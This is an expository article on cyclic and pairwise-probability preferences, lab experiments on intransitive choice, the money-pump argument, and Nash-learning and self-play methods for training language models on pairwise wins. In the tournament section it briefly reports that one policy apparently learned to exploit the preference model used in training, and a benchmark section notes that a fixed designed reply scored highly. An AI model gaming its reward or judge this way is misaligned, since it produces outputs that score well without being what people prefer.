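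Leaderboards have the same problem when they include several versions of one model. According to *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), redundant entries can distort Elo ratings, the chess-style scores that many leaderboards use. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging, which scores each model by its average result against a maximal lottery over the models. Adding exact copies of a model doesn't affect these scores. But repeating a prompt can change the maximal lottery as well as the rewards if prompts act as voters, as they did in the cycle of A, B and C. For example, repeating a maths question gives maths more votes.

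## Whether people and rational choosers compare lotteries this way

Nobody has asked Ruth whether she wants the policy that is more likely to give her the better answer. Psychologists and economists have asked people similar questions about lotteries over money. Decision theorists have debated whether a reasonable person could have preferences that form a cycle.

### An experiment built to find cycles

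In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three lotteries, modelled on the Steinhaus-Trybuła paradox. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. In the set that produced the most cycles, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. The students chose between the lotteries in each pair, ranked each set of three, did an unrelated task and then repeated the choices and rankings. At the end, each student drew one question at random and played the lottery they had chosen in it for cash.

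Someone with PC preferences would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The table shows how often the students did so, averaged over both rounds.

| Pair | More likely winner | Its chance of winning | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | 67% | 28.5% |
| Y and Z | Y | 67% | 35.5% |
| Z and X | Z | 56% | 27% |

Most students chose the less likely winner in every pair. The majority choices still formed a cycle, but in the opposite direction: Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z.

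One of the 11 sets was a control, made of bets like those in older experiments, and only 6 percent of the students' answers to it formed a cycle. In the other ten sets, the figure ranged from 18 to 59 percent and averaged about 26 percent, with 19 percent cycling in the opposite direction to PC preferences and 7 percent in the same direction. Butler and Pogrebna had expected some conflict because they gave the riskiest lottery in most sets the highest average prize, and sets like that had tended to produce the opposite cycle in earlier research.

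The students' choices also depended on which other lotteries were available. When the same pair came up again, 68 percent of choices stayed the same. But when students who had chosen Z over Y ranked all three lotteries, they kept Z above Y only 47 percent of the time.

### The evidence for Blavatskyy's conditions

Blavatskyy had claimed, more narrowly, that people use the rule as a shortcut when two lotteries have similar average prizes. He cites his own earlier experiment, in which people choosing between lotteries with equal averages usually chose the one more likely to pay more. Butler and Pogrebna deliberately avoided such pairs, so their results don't contradict his claim.

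Blavatskyy also reviewed experiments on the separate conditions behind the rule. One condition, betweenness, requires any mixture of two equally good lotteries to be just as good as either. In one group of studies, about 68 percent of people satisfied it, 24 percent seemed to dislike mixing and 8 percent seemed to like it. When every lottery gave some probability to each of three outcomes, about 76 percent satisfied it, and violations in the two directions were nearly balanced. Blavatskyy argues that random mistakes could explain the imbalance in the first group. But expected utility also satisfies betweenness, so these results can't show which of the two theories people follow.

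Fanning-in is more informative because expected utility violates it. It implies that people take more risks when the best outcome is almost certain and fewer when the worst is. Blavatskyy cites a 1989 experiment by Conlisk in which 80 percent of people chose the riskier gamble when most of the probability was on the best outcome. Other experiments, going back to Allais in 1953, found the reverse pattern. Even the results that support fanning-in show only a tendency towards it, whereas PC preference requires people to ignore the sizes of the prizes altogether.

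### Telling cycles from noise

People who change their minds can appear to have cyclic preferences when they don't. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an academic who teaches in three buildings and always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. She has a consistent ranking on any given day, but her choices over time combine three different rankings, like those of Ruth, Omar and Lena.

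Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether published data fit a model in which each choice follows a ranking, but the ranking can vary from one choice to the next. Under this model, as with pooled annotators, the shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A can add up to at most 200 percent. Of 107 sets of group data, 12 fell outside the model's limits, only four of them significantly. At a 5 percent significance level, chance alone could produce about that many significant violations.

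In Butler and Pogrebna's strongest set, the shares add up to 209 percent, above the 200 percent maximum for any mixture of rankings. But random mistakes could also push the total over 200. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of someone who always prefers X to Y to Z, but makes mistakes on 10 percent of choices between X and Y, 10 percent between Y and Z, and 30 percent between Z and X. The shares are then 90, 90 and 30 percent, a total of 210. The test can also miss real cycles. If a third of people have one cycle, a third have the opposite cycle and a third rank the lotteries X, Y, Z, the total is only 167 percent.

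Birnbaum instead asks each question twice and treats a changed answer as a mistake. If people make mistakes with probability e, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10 percent would explain why 18 percent of answers change. The model uses the combinations of repeated answers to estimate an error rate for each question and the share of people who truly hold each pattern of preferences.

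Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied this method to the Warwick data. He estimated that 51 percent of the students truly had the opposite cycle in the set above, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 62 percent. The estimates for two other sets were 34 and 38 percent, and the average over all 11 sets was 18 percent. In those three sets, no student gave the PC cycle both times, although the rule predicts that everyone would. Birnbaum therefore rejects the rule as a description of how people choose. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, accepts that the evidence for the opposite cycle is the more convincing.

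The 51 percent figure is less certain than its interval suggests because the model fits that set badly. The model assumes that people's true preferences don't change between rounds. But 33 of the 59 students who first gave the opposite cycle later gave another pattern, while only 13 students switched to it. Ranking the lotteries between rounds may have changed some students' preferences.

In the 2021 study, Birnbaum gave four of the sets to 24 new students, who answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions. He excluded two whose answers were close to random. The most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the other 22, but seven of the 22 showed statistically significant cycles at least some of the time. Only one student's answers fitted the PC rule throughout. Another began with mostly transitive answers but gave the PC cycle every time in the last eight sessions.

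Other studies disagree about how common cycles are, partly because they use different tests. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, report that few people showed the predicted cycles in repeats of Tversky's 1969 experiment. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six repeats and found many people whose majority choices formed cycles, but the academic with three classrooms would also fail that test. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which tested moral preferences instead of gambles, the choices of all 28 participants fitted a single ranking with some noise.

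Some people seem to have cyclic preferences, but very few consistently choose the lottery more likely to give the better outcome. Brandl and Brandt overstate the evidence when they say that recent experiments support PC preferences.

### What annotators' labels leave open

Annotators normally judge two answers, not two probability distributions, so Ruth's labels don't show which policy she would choose. To find out, a developer would have to describe both distributions to her, or show her many answers from each, and ask which she prefers.

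Brandt and colleagues point out that PC comparisons are mentally demanding because they involve multiplying probabilities. They are easier when one policy always gives the same answer. To compare a mixture with a policy that always answers b, Ruth only has to ask whether the mixture is more likely to give her something better than b or something worse. Strict preferences based only on comparisons of this kind never form a cycle.

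Finding few cycles in the labels wouldn't show that people's preferences between lotteries are transitive, either. Three comparisons of freshly drawn outcomes form a cycle less than a third of the time, so Rubinstein and Segal conclude that mostly consistent choices don't prove transitivity.

### Avoiding regret

Brandt and colleagues offer an appealing interpretation of PC preference as minimising the chance of regret. Suppose Ruth picks one of two policies, sees both policies' answers and regrets her choice if the other policy's answer is better. If one policy is m and the other always answers b, her chance of regret is 30 percent if she picks m and 40 percent if she picks the other, so she should pick m.

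Under this interpretation, only the likelihood of regret matters, not its size. Regret theory gives large regrets extra weight, so Blavatskyy classifies PC preference as regret-seeking. That extra weight can explain the cycle that appeared most often at Warwick. Someone who takes the certain £10 may dwell on missing £27, even though Z usually pays less than £10.

This explanation works only if one draw determines both prizes. Birnbaum illustrates regret theory with a formula that gives the difference between prizes x and y a weight of |x^0.4 − y^0.4|^1.3. If the prizes of X and Z are matched in the order listed, £27 is always paired with £15, and the formula produces the opposite cycle. If the draws are independent, £27 is sometimes paired with £3. That large gap makes Z better than X under the formula, which then ranks the lotteries Z, Y, X, without a cycle. The Warwick lotteries were independent,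 so the formula explains the students' choices only if they compared the prizes position by position, as if a single draw decided both.

PC preferences also depend on how the policies' random draws are related. Suppose three policies each give a, b and c with equal probability, but a shared draw determines all their answers.

| Shared draw | First policy | Second policy | Third policy |
|---|---|---|---|
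| 1 | a | c | b |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 3 | c | b | a |

By Ruth's ranking, the second policy beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each two thirds of the time. The preferences therefore form a cycle even though the three policies have the same distribution. If the draws were independent, as the definition of PC preference assumes, all three policies would tie.

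The regret interpretation also works best when people learn the outcome of the lottery they didn't choose, because someone who never sees it may have little reason to care about this kind of regret.

### A reasonable cycle

Choosing in a cycle is sometimes sensible. Butler and Pogrebna describe three investment portfolios. Portfolio A earns $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B earns $3 million for certain, and C earns $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. A broker who gets a bonus for beating one rival portfolio should therefore choose A against B, B against C, and C against A.

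But this broker could be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. She wants the bonus, and her chance of getting it with A depends on the rival. The example doesn't show that someone who keeps the portfolio's earnings should choose the same way. Butler sees no point in replacing transitive theories with a non-transitive one for all choices, but thinks transitive theories should state where they don't apply. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further, arguing that some intransitive preferences are rational because choice is essentially comparative.

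### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. We can use the earlier version of Ruth's cycle with five responses, ranked a to e. Policy p always answers c, q answers a 40 percent of the time and d otherwise, and r answers b 60 percent of the time and e otherwise. The argument has five premises:

1. Ruth prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p.
2. She will pay a small fee to exchange a policy for one she prefers, however much she has already paid.
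3. She considers each exchange separately, comparing only the policy she has with the one on offer.
4. A trader can keep offering her these exchanges, one at a time.
5. It is irrational to keep paying only to return to where one started.

Suppose Ruth has q. She pays a penny to exchange it for p, another to exchange p for r, and a third to exchange r for q. She now has her original policy back but is three pence poorer, and the trader can start again. If the other premises are acceptable, the preferences in the first premise must be irrational.

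The second premise can fail, because PC preferences can be very sensitive to small fees. In the original cycle, r answered d instead of e, so q and r gave the same answer 24 percent of the time. With a fee, Ruth would count each of those ties as a loss for q. Since q's margin over r was only 4 percentage points, she would refuse to pay for that exchange and the pump would stop. The version with five responses has no ties, so the pump works as long as every difference between responses matters more to her than the fee.

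Ruth could also reject the third premise and plan ahead. If she knows there will be exactly three offers, she can see that exchanging p for r will lead her to exchange r for q, which she likes less than p. So she pays once for p and then stops. This reasoning depends on knowing which offer is last.

Fishburn replies, in a passage Brandl and Brandt quote, that the money pump "applies transitive thinking [in the form of money] to an intransitive world". Ruth prefers the result of each exchange to what she had before, but she also prefers her original position to the final one. These preferences form another cycle, and someone who accepts cycles won't infer from three improvements that the overall change is an improvement. The money pump argument may therefore not persuade someone who already rejects transitivity, but Ruth has still lost money that she wants.

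### Picking a mixture and staying with it

Brandl and Brandt reply that the trader succeeds by offering only two policies at a time. If Ruth could choose any mixture of p, q and r, she could pick her most preferred one, which uses p about 41 percent of the time and q and r about 29 percent each. That mixture ties with each of the three policies, so she would have no reason to pay to exchange it.

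She must also refuse free trades between options she ranks equally. If she accepted p in exchange for the mixture, which ties with it, the trader could then charge her to swap p for r and restart the money pump.

The reply is much weaker when Ruth isn't offered a mixture. If she makes one herself by choosing p, q or r at random with the right probabilities, and the choice gives her p, she will prefer r and pay to exchange. The mixture protects her only if the choice between policies stays unresolved until she gets her answer, or if she can commit to the result.

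If Ruth has to choose one of the three policies and keep it, no trader can exploit her, but whichever policy she considers, she prefers another. Rubinstein and Segal describe this indecisiveness as a common argument for transitivity. Brandl and Brandt's guarantee of an unbeaten choice doesn't help, because it requires a menu that includes mixtures.

Ruth could instead pick the policy most likely to give the best of the three answers. With independent draws, q does so 40 percent of the time, r 36 percent and p 24 percent, so she would choose q. But if r became unavailable, she would switch to p, which beats q 60 percent of the time. This rule ends her indecision, but it violates the contraction requirement described earlier.

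## Training language models on pairwise wins

Developers can also use pairwise comparisons to train a new policy instead of choosing among existing ones, in two steps similar to those of RLHF. They first fit a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, then adjust the policy until the model predicts that no other policy would beat it.

### Models that compare two responses

The most direct approach is to give a language model the prompt and both responses, and train it to output the probability that people prefer the first. Munos and colleagues did this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, using 92,820 comparisons of summaries. The loss for each comparison is −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻), where y⁺ is the response people preferred and y⁻ is the other. The loss doesn't use a reward, so the model can learn any pattern of preference probabilities, including a cycle. The model agreed with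 people's choices on about 78 percent of test comparisons, compared with 76 percent for a reward model of the same size.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* points out two drawbacks. The prediction depends on which response comes first, even when developers shuffle the order during training. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, because 100 responses form 4,950 pairs, whereas a reward model needs only 100 runs.

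The same paper's General Preference Model avoids both problems. It turns each response into a vector, a short list of numbers, and compares the vectors with a fixed formula. If y has the vector (v₁, v₂) and z has (w₁, w₂), then

s(y, z) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ and P(y ≻ z) = σ(s(y, z)).

Swapping the responses flips the sign of s, so the two shares add up to one. If the second number is 1 for every response, the score is v₁ − w₁, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. For longer vectors, the score is the sum of the same expression over each successive pair of numbers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this formula to SSB utility, although the score here is linear in the vectors, not in the lotteries.

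Placing a, b and c at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 produces a cycle in which each response scores 0.87 against the next. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 gives each response a two-thirds chance of beating the next, as in the cycle of Ruth, Omar and Lena. For n responses, vectors with 2n entries can reproduce any set of pairwise shares strictly between 0 and 1.

However, a language model has far more possible responses than a vector has numbers. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the case where one response beats every member of a cycle. Vectors of two numbers can't represent this. A response beats only those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so all the responses it beats lie within the same half turn. Those responses are ordered by angle and can't form a cycle. Longer vectors can represent some of these patterns, but for any fixed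 length there is a cycle for which no single response can beat all the members.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward:

s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + v(y)ᵀ W v(z),

where W is a fixed matrix that makes the last term change sign when y and z change places. If the vectors in the circle example keep their length of 1 and the last term therefore never exceeds 1, a response with a reward of 2 beats any response with a reward of 0 at least 73 percent of the time, whatever cycle the others form. The working version limits rewards to a fixed range, so it keeps this guarantee only if the range is wide enough.

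### Whether better predictions reveal cycles

Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick a good answer from several candidates. The table shows average accuracy over six subject areas. For the models that have vectors, it gives the result for the better of two vector lengths.

| Underlying language model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
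|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid model beats the better of its two competitors by 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points. These gains are weak evidence that human preferences cycle, because the benchmark contains no cycles, so a reward that always put the good answers above the bad ones would get a perfect score.

The gains are also about as large as the effects of minor design choices. Removing one component at a time changed average accuracy by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. The highest Llama score, 71.25 percent, came from a version that did not require vectors to have length 1. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several correct answers, but that lead is 0.98 points for both language models, or one question out of 102.

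As with the Chatbot Arena votes, a cyclic part doesn't mean that majorities cycle. The theory behind the hybrid model splits any table of scores into differences between rewards and a remainder, where a response's reward is its average score against all responses. The earlier shares of 73 percent for a over b, 73 percent for b over c and 60 percent for a over c give scores, in log-odds, of 1, 1 and 0.41. The rewards of a, b and c are then 0.47, 0 and −0.47. Subtracting the reward differences from the scores leaves 0.53 for each of a over b, b over c and c over a. This remainder is a cycle, even though majorities rank the responses a, b, c. A cyclic part can therefore improve predictions just because the Bradley-Terry curve has the wrong shape.

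In practice the ranking and cyclic parts don't separate cleanly either. The split requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

A better test would compare the hybrid with an equally flexible model that can't represent cycles, using prompts that many people have judged. On artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model. This result confirms the theorem about vectors but provides no evidence about human preferences.

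### One step of Nash learning

Munos and colleagues proposed training a policy to win comparisons instead of earning reward. The goal is a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game described earlier, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* later proved that an equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery if ties count as half a win.

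Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats a three-part step:

1. Build an opponent by mixing the current policy π with the reference model: o(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ). Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the pull towards the reference model.
2. Calculate W(y, o), each response's probability of beating the opponent.
3. Set the new policy to be proportional to o(y) · e^(η W(y, o)), which favours responses that beat the opponent often.

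Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two thirds of the time. The reference model gives all three the same probability, η is 2 and τ is 0.1.

| Response | Current policy | Opponent | Wins against opponent | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 55.2% | 53.1% | 58.4% |
| b | 30% | 31.7% | 43.0% | 27.4% |
| c | 10% | 13.2% | 53.9% | 14.2% |

Response c does best because it beats a, which the opponent chooses most often. Repeating the step, with η shrinking on a set schedule, leads to the equal mixture.

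The full calculation requires every possible response, so Munos and colleagues replaced it with sampling for language models. The current policy generates one response, the opponent generates another, and the preference model compares them. Training then makes the first response more likely if its win probability minus one half is greater than a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and less likely otherwise.

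### Why chasing the latest opponent goes in circles

A simpler method would train the policy against itself. If each new policy were the best reply to the last one, training would cycle from a policy that always answers a to one that always answers c, then b, then a again.

Small steps don't solve this. Without the reference model, the step above would turn 60, 30 and 10 percent into 63.8, 25.2 and 11.0 percent, which is further from the equal mixture. To see why, multiply the three probabilities together. Their product is largest when they are equal, so a falling product means the policy is moving away. Each step multiplies the product by

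e^(1.5η) / Z³,

because the three win probabilities always add up to 1.5 and Z is the total that the new probabilities are divided by. Z is the average of e^(ηW) over the policy's own responses. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, and a policy beats itself half the time, so Z is at least e^(η/2). The factor is therefore never more than 1, and it is less than 1 unless the policy is already the equal mixture or gives some response no chance at all. The policy spirals outwards, favouring a, then c, then b, more heavily on each round.

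Averaging over the whole history fixes this. Suppose that over T rounds of self-play, no fixed policy q would have beaten the sequence π₁, …, π_T by an average margin of more than ε. Many standard methods, including small steps of the kind above, guarantee an ε that shrinks like 1/√T. Let π̄ be the policy that picks one of the T past policies at random for each answer. Then

M(q, π̄) = (1/T) Σ M(q, π_t) ≤ ε for every q,

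so π̄ is nearly unbeaten even if the individual policies go round in circles. The drawback is that someone has to store and run all the past models. Averaging their parameters is cheaper, but it produces a different policy.

### How the reference model changes the target

The pull towards the reference model lets Nash-MD's latest policy converge, with no need for an average. It also changes where the policy ends up. At the equilibrium of the game with the penalty,

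π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(W(y, π)/τ).

This is the RLHF solution with a win probability in place of the reward. The trained policy is unbeaten only in a game that penalises every rival for moving away from the reference model. Suppose, for example, that a and b are the only responses and 60 percent of people prefer a. A maximal lottery always answers a. If the reference model answers a only 10 percent of the time and τ is 0.1, the penalised equilibrium answers a 23 percent of the time, and a policy that always answers a would beat it 58 percent of the time. Reducing τ to 0.02 raises the share of a to 94 percent.

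Convergence can be slow. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Their experiments used a τ of 0.008 and 10,000 steps, which makes the bound 12.5. That is too large to show that the policy is close to the equilibrium. The proof also assumes exact updates, not sampled ones.

Some methods do not use the penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses an "optimistic" form of self-play, which extrapolates from the last two rounds to anticipate the next. The paper proves that the latest policy converges quickly to the original equilibrium, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a nonzero probability. The cycle of a, b and c meets this condition, but a real prompt almost never would, because the unbeaten policy would sometimes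 have to produce gibberish.

### What happens when the preference model is wrong

All these methods find a policy that is unbeaten according to the preference model, which may misrepresent people's preferences. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how much error the approach can tolerate in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. They replace each true share t with a payoff Ψ(t) and ask which functions Ψ preserve the equilibrium's good properties, assuming that no two responses tie.

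For the policy to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, it is necessary and sufficient that

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t is above one half, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t is below it.

The payoffs only have to be on the correct side of the midpoint. A preference model can identify every majority correctly and still be far off about how large the majorities are.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the policy should at least stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If Ψ is continuous at one half, this requires a further condition:

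Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½).

The predictions for the two orders of a pair must add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several pairwise models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee this. A developer can enforce it by running the model in both orders and averaging, which doubles the computation. The General Preference Model satisfies the condition automatically.

Log-odds payoffs, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), meet both conditions, and under the Bradley-Terry model they turn the game into ordinary reward maximisation. They can change how often the policy uses each response, though usually not by much. For example, if 55 percent prefer a to b, 60 percent prefer b to c and 70 percent prefer c to a, the equilibrium policy under win-probability payoffs uses a, b and c 28.6, 57.1 and 14.3 percent of the time. Under log-odds payoffs, the figures are 27.9, 58.3 and 13.8 percent.

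Some researchers want minority views to appear in proportion to their support, so that a 51–49 split between two responses leads to a 51–49 policy. Such a policy chooses each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff that depends only on pairwise shares can make this policy the unique equilibrium in general. The theorem concerns games without a penalty, and other researchers have reached the same target by modifying the RLHF objective.

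### Self-play methods since 2024

Swamy and colleagues proposed self-play preference optimisation (SPO) in 2024. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is the fraction of its comparisons with the others that it wins. The model is then trained on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A method with nearly the same name, SPPO, trains the new policy by least squares. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the loss is the average of

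[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(W(y, π_t) − ½)]²

over responses from the current policy π_t. With η = 1, a response that wins 75 percent of the time should become about 1.28 times as likely. This is the plain self-play step from the three-response example, so its guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, although developers normally keep only one of them.

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model so that the latest policy converges, according to *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026). Among later extensions, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) seeks out responses that the current policy rarely produces, since the policy otherwise learns little about them from self-play. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash training to image generators and describes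 a version with more than two players.

Direct Nash Optimization, also from 2024, departs far from its theory in practice. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the model writes five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o scores these and one response of its own from 0 to 6. Pairs with a large enough gap in score become training data for direct preference optimisation, which merges RLHF's two steps. Tsai and colleagues say that this procedure does not inherit the theory's guarantees. It also can't learn a cycle of preferences from any one set of scores, because giving each response a single score puts them in order.

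### An experiment with three colours

In *Jackpot!*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested SPO against RLHF on a task with a known correct answer. They asked a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. For each test, they generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population and trained one copy of the model with each method.

| Population | RLHF's answer | SPO's answer |
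|---|---|---|
| 3 rank blue, red, green; 2 rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| The same people without green | Blue | Blue |
| Equal numbers rank red, blue, green; green, red, blue; and blue, green, red | Green | Each colour about a third of the time |

Where the table lists a single colour, that colour had a probability close to one. In the first population, 60 percent prefer blue to either alternative, but red has the highest Borda score. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, changed RLHF's result but not SPO's. Where the preferences form a cycle, RLHF settled on an arbitrary colour.

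The results closely match the theory and show that the difference between the rules persists in actual training. But the test used one prompt with three one-word answers, so the data covered every pair hundreds of times. The experiment doesn't show that SPO can find an unbeaten policy among the vast number of possible responses to a real prompt.

### A tournament between trained policies

Munos and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 14 policies for summarising text, all trained from the same starting model. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The table shows the win rates of five policies.

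| Policy | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against the best Nash-MD policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | 50% | 40.2% |
| Plain self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Best Nash-MD policy | 98.2% | 59.8% | 50% |
| Self-play with averaged parameters | 98.0% | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Trained only to beat the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |

The best Nash-MD policy beat all 13 others, so it is the maximal lottery for this tournament. If the policies were ranked only by their results against the starting model, it would have tied for sixth. The policy trained specifically to beat the starting model did worst against it. Munos and colleagues suspect that this policy had learned to exploit the smaller preference model used in training.

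The researchers say that Nash-MD's 59.8 percent win rate against RLHF is not a clean comparison of the two methods. Each method used a different model of human preferences, and the Nash-MD policies were also penalised less for departing from the reference model.

The full results contain a cycle. RLHF beat plain self-play 51.1 percent of the time, self-play beat the policy with averaged parameters 51.2 percent of the time, and that policy beat RLHF 51.0 percent of the time. All three results are within the margin of error, so the policies may be equally good.

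### Scores against a fixed opponent

Most other experiments report win rates against one fixed model, with a language model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts, Tsai and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent in three rounds. Mistral 7B rose from 6.8 to 18.4 percent, while its average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, and each figure comes from a single training run.

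The ranking of methods depended on the opponent. After one round, Llama was 2 points ahead of a version trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation against GPT-4o, but 5 points behind it against an older GPT-4. Tsai and colleagues also cite two reasons to distrust high scores on this benchmark. A program that gave the same specially designed reply to every prompt scored 86.5 percent, and a similar Llama model trained with SimPO, a method that assumes a scalar reward, scored 44.7 percent. INPO's reported score is 42.6 percent, from a different starting model.

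Huang and colleagues compared preference models within one self-play method, SPPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, SPPO scored 40.9 percent with a Bradley-Terry model and 42.1 percent with the General Preference Model. Their own method, which combines the hybrid model with a changing objective, reached 46.8 percent. In round t, this objective multiplies the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The first round therefore ignores the cyclic part, and the third gives it a weight of only 0.42, against 1.58 for the reward part. The improvement can't be attributed to the cyclic part when training gives it so little weight.

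None of these scores shows whether a policy is unbeaten. A policy can do well against GPT-4o and still lose to a rival that nobody has tried. A direct test would train new opponents to beat the finished policy, then have people, or at least a judge not involved in the training, compare their answers. If the opponents kept winning, the policy would be far from equilibrium. If they failed, that would be good evidence that the policy is unbeaten, but not proof, since a stronger opponent might still exist.

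### What developers use now

Reward fitting remains the standard approach, according to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning as a proof of concept. The policies in the experiments above had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. So far the results give developers little reason to switch, because the clearest advantage appeared with three colours and simpler methods have reached similar scores on ordinary prompts.
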